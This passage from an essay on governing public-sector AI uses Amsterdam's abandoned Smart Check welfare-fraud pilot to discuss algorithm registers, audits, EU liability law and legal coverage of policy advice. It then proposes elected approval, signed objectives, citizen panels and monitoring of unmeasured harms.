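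Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The precautions did some good, because the city had set criteria for success, measured the results against them and stopped when the model failed. But the work done beforehand had not predicted that failure. The most important factors seem to have been a live test and then a politician who expected hard questions from a forum.

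It is less clear whether Amsterdam would have stopped a model that worked. If 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, the figure the Participation Council gave, that would be about 48 of the 1,600. A perfect model would have found all 48, and the council could still have objected to the city scoring the other 1,552 people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. His question was outside the scope of the bias tests, which assessed the system only for the purpose already chosen.

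The process was still unfair after the city stopped the pilot. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on these biases but had postponed it several times by 2025.

### Registers, audits and liability

Registers of government algorithms let outsiders find out that a system exists, which a forum needs to know before it can question anyone. But their usefulness depends on what officials write in them. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check lists the system as out of use. When the city last changed the entry, in September 2025, it still described the model as better than staff at choosing cases and fairer on almost every sensitive characteristic, and it did not give the pilot's results. A council member in another city considering a similar tool could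 read the entry and conclude that Amsterdam's had worked.

Independent audits can correct this kind of account. Journalists learned what happened in the pilot because Amsterdam gave them the model and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented the city from sharing. Lighthouse Reports suggests this arrangement could become a template for auditing other public systems. But the journalists had to trust the city, which ran the calculations and could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

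An audit has more effect when a regulator can act on it. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet revealed disparities in a model that Sweden's social insurance agency used to look for benefit fraud. The data protection authority became involved the following June, and the agency suspended the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The AI Act will not guarantee outside audits of such systems, because providers will certify their own compliance for most of the listed high-risk uses, including benefits and employment.

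Liability law applies after harm occurs, but it can influence what companies do beforehand. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes either defect or causation too difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

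The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. If an AI system in an insulin pump gave a patient the wrong dose, she could claim against the manufacturer. A tenant who lost £200 a month because an AI system recommended a lower income limit could not, even if a programming error caused the recommendation.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault led to what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive might have helped people harmed by a careless lender or employer, but it would probably have done little for people harmed by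 a lawful policy, since they would still have had to show that someone broke a legal duty to them.

### Rules for cases and rules for policies

Critics could argue that all these rules protect people from decisions about their own cases but mostly don't cover advice on general policy. To test this, suppose the employment ministry could use its system to allocate the hundred training places in either of two ways. The system could rank 1,000 applicants and offer places to the top 100, or it could advise the minister how many places to give each area, and officials would then fill them by lottery. If the objective stayed the same, the region would get no places under either design.

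| Rule | What brings it into play | Ranking the applicants | Advising on each area's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a serious effect on a person | Yes, if officials rely heavily on the ranking | No |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement | Only if no official is meaningfully involved | No |
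| AI Act, high-risk duties | A listed use, such as admission to vocational training | Yes, from December 2027 | Probably not |
| Canada's directive | An administrative decision that affects someone's rights or interests | Yes | Probably not |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Probably | Possibly |

The claim largely passes this test. A European government could probably adopt something like the UAE's Cabinet adviser without taking on any of the AI Act's high-risk duties. The ministry could also avoid most of the rules in the table by using the same objective to divide the budget instead of to rank applicants.

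But there are exceptions. The US memorandum covers effects on health and safety, so it might apply if an agency relied mainly on a system's advice to decide which clinics to close. The AI Act counts some systems that help run roads, water and electricity as high-risk, although Article 27 exempts them from the rights assessment. It also regulates systems designed to influence elections. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, which could include the model behind a cabinet's AI adviser, must assess risks to society as a whole, but the cabinet doesn't share that duty. A government must label AI-written text that it publishes to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

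Policies must also comply with laws that aren't specific to AI. Public authorities in Britain must consider how their policies will affect groups such as women, older people and disabled people. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty, because the force had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The duty would apply to closing 35 day centres whether the idea came from a machine or a civil servant. Like the *Tameside* duty, it requires the minister to inform herself properly but doesn't stop her from closing the centres.

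The AI Act comes closest to addressing a system's objective in its rules on documentation. Its definition of an AI system, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* reproduces, refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". Annex IV requires the provider of a high-risk system to document what the system "is designed to optimise for". Regulators can ask to see this document, but the provider doesn't have to publish it, and the Act doesn't require any elected body to approve its contents.

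### Approval by an elected body

Green would make public bodies justify a system before they could put it to high-stakes use. He calls this two-stage process *institutional oversight*, as opposed to oversight by the official who reviews each output.

First, the agency would explain in writing why it should use the system at all. Some uses, perhaps including police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the system was. For the rest, Green considers how much human discretion a decision requires and how trustworthy the system is. A trustworthy system could do most of the work where officials are only applying a settled rule. Where officials have to balance conflicting goals, they should make the decision, and a system should help only if careful research shows that it improves their decisions. The agency would also have to test how well people and the system work together,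 first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it.

In the second stage, the agency would publish its justification and could not proceed until the public or an elected body approved it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. If a system later did harm, people would ask whether the agency should have adopted it, and the agency's leaders would find it harder to blame an employee for failing at a task that nobody had shown to be possible.

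In Amsterdam, this would have put Smart Check before the city council while members could still reject it. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling people is justified. A vote would have given her a chance to raise them.

Green's process takes time. If a city has 60 high-stakes systems and reconsiders each one every two years, its council must review 30 a year, and members without expert help may approve whatever officials propose. Delay also hurts people when the new system is better than the one it would replace. An elected majority can still approve an objective that harms a minority, though the minority would at least know who voted for it.

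### A signature on the objective

A smaller change would be to require a named official to sign and publish the objective and its weights. Caputo already wants agencies to record how they set such figures. A signature would also identify an official whom parliament could summon.

For the hundred training places, the document could fit on one page. It would record that the system maximises total exits from unemployment and counts every exit equally, which leaves the region with no places. It would also record that the region would rank ahead of the city if each of its exits counted for more than 1.2 city exits, and that nobody has estimated how long the jobs will last. An official who signed that page could not later blame the choice on the arithmetic. A minister who saw it might well change the weight before anyone lost a place.

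The British government has a similar procedure for spending. The most senior official in each department answers personally to parliament for how the department uses public money. If a minister wants to spend it in a way the official considers improper or poor value, the official can ask for a written direction, which transfers responsibility to the minister and normally becomes public. An official who disliked an objective could likewise refuse to sign it without a direction. Officials would then have a good reason to put their doubts in writing, and parliament could see which minister had overruled them.

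The main danger is that the person who signs the objective becomes a more senior scapegoat. If a minister demands a plan that saves £50 million and leaves an official to find weights that produce that saving, the official's signature hides the minister's part in the choice. The minister should therefore sign any objective that determines who loses from a policy. Officials who fear blame may also prefer a familiar measure to a better one. A coalition that can agree only if its aims stay vague, as in the emergency lending example, may have no objective for anyone to sign.

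For a language model, an official could sign the model's instructions and the results of tests on how it trades one harm against another. Each major update would need new tests and a new signature.

### Public deliberation on the weights

A government could also ask the people a weight will affect to help choose it. The liver committee, for example, could ask a panel of citizens how to compare 12 more years of life for a man of 65 with 35 more for a woman of 30. Doctors would explain the evidence to the panel, and patients of different ages would say what they thought was at stake. The committee could then design its score to reflect the panel's conclusions.

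A panel need not be expensive compared with building the system. Paying sixty people €150 a day for six days would cost €54,000, about a tenth of what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check, though organisers and experts would add to the bill. Making the panel representative is harder. People with three jobs or a sick parent have little time for meetings, and they may be the ones who depend most on the policy. Some groups will refuse to discuss a weight at all, as the community in the reservoir example might.

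Amsterdam's experience also shows why the government should decide beforehand what happens if people reject the whole idea. The Participation Council changed some details of Smart Check but could not stop it. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam (2024), the city abolished the council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that it was not working properly. That decision may have had nothing to do with Smart Check. The government could not ignore a panel whose decisions were binding, but voters could not remove the panel's members for making bad ones. An advisory panel would probably be better, with a minister required to explain publicly any departure from its advice.

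### Monitoring what the objective leaves out

Even a careful signatory and a good panel will miss some harms, so a ministry needs to look for losses its system doesn't count. It will rarely find them in the system's own data.

In the day-centre case, the minister could close 12 of the 35 centres first and survey families from those centres and from the ones still open. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per cent in the share of relatives who leave work within a year, she would need answers from about 700 families in each group, and more if families at the same centre tended to have similar experiences. She could also decide in advance that if the share rose by more than a set amount, such as five percentage points, the closures would stop until parliament had debated them.

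Delaying 23 closures for a year in a trial like this means about 390 hospital admissions that the ministry could have prevented, if each closure contributes equally to the 600 extra admissions that the full plan would prevent each year. A minister might still think the delay worthwhile, since keeping a centre open is much easier than finding its staff and patients again after it has closed.

Monitoring can also intrude on people's lives. To check whether a system treats ethnic groups equally, an agency needs to know or estimate people's ethnicity. The European Union used the Omnibus to let more organisations process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary. The relatives might not want the ministry to know why they left their jobs, so an audit office or a university could run the survey and publish only totals.

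Whoever designs the survey can overlook a harm, just as whoever wrote the objective did. If the ministry asks relatives about their jobs but not about their health, it may again conclude that nothing is wrong. An open question about what has changed since the centre closed would help, as would a complaints line that someone outside the ministry monitors. If the first 12 closures did serious harm that nobody had thought to measure, the minister could then hear about it while the other 23 centres were still open.
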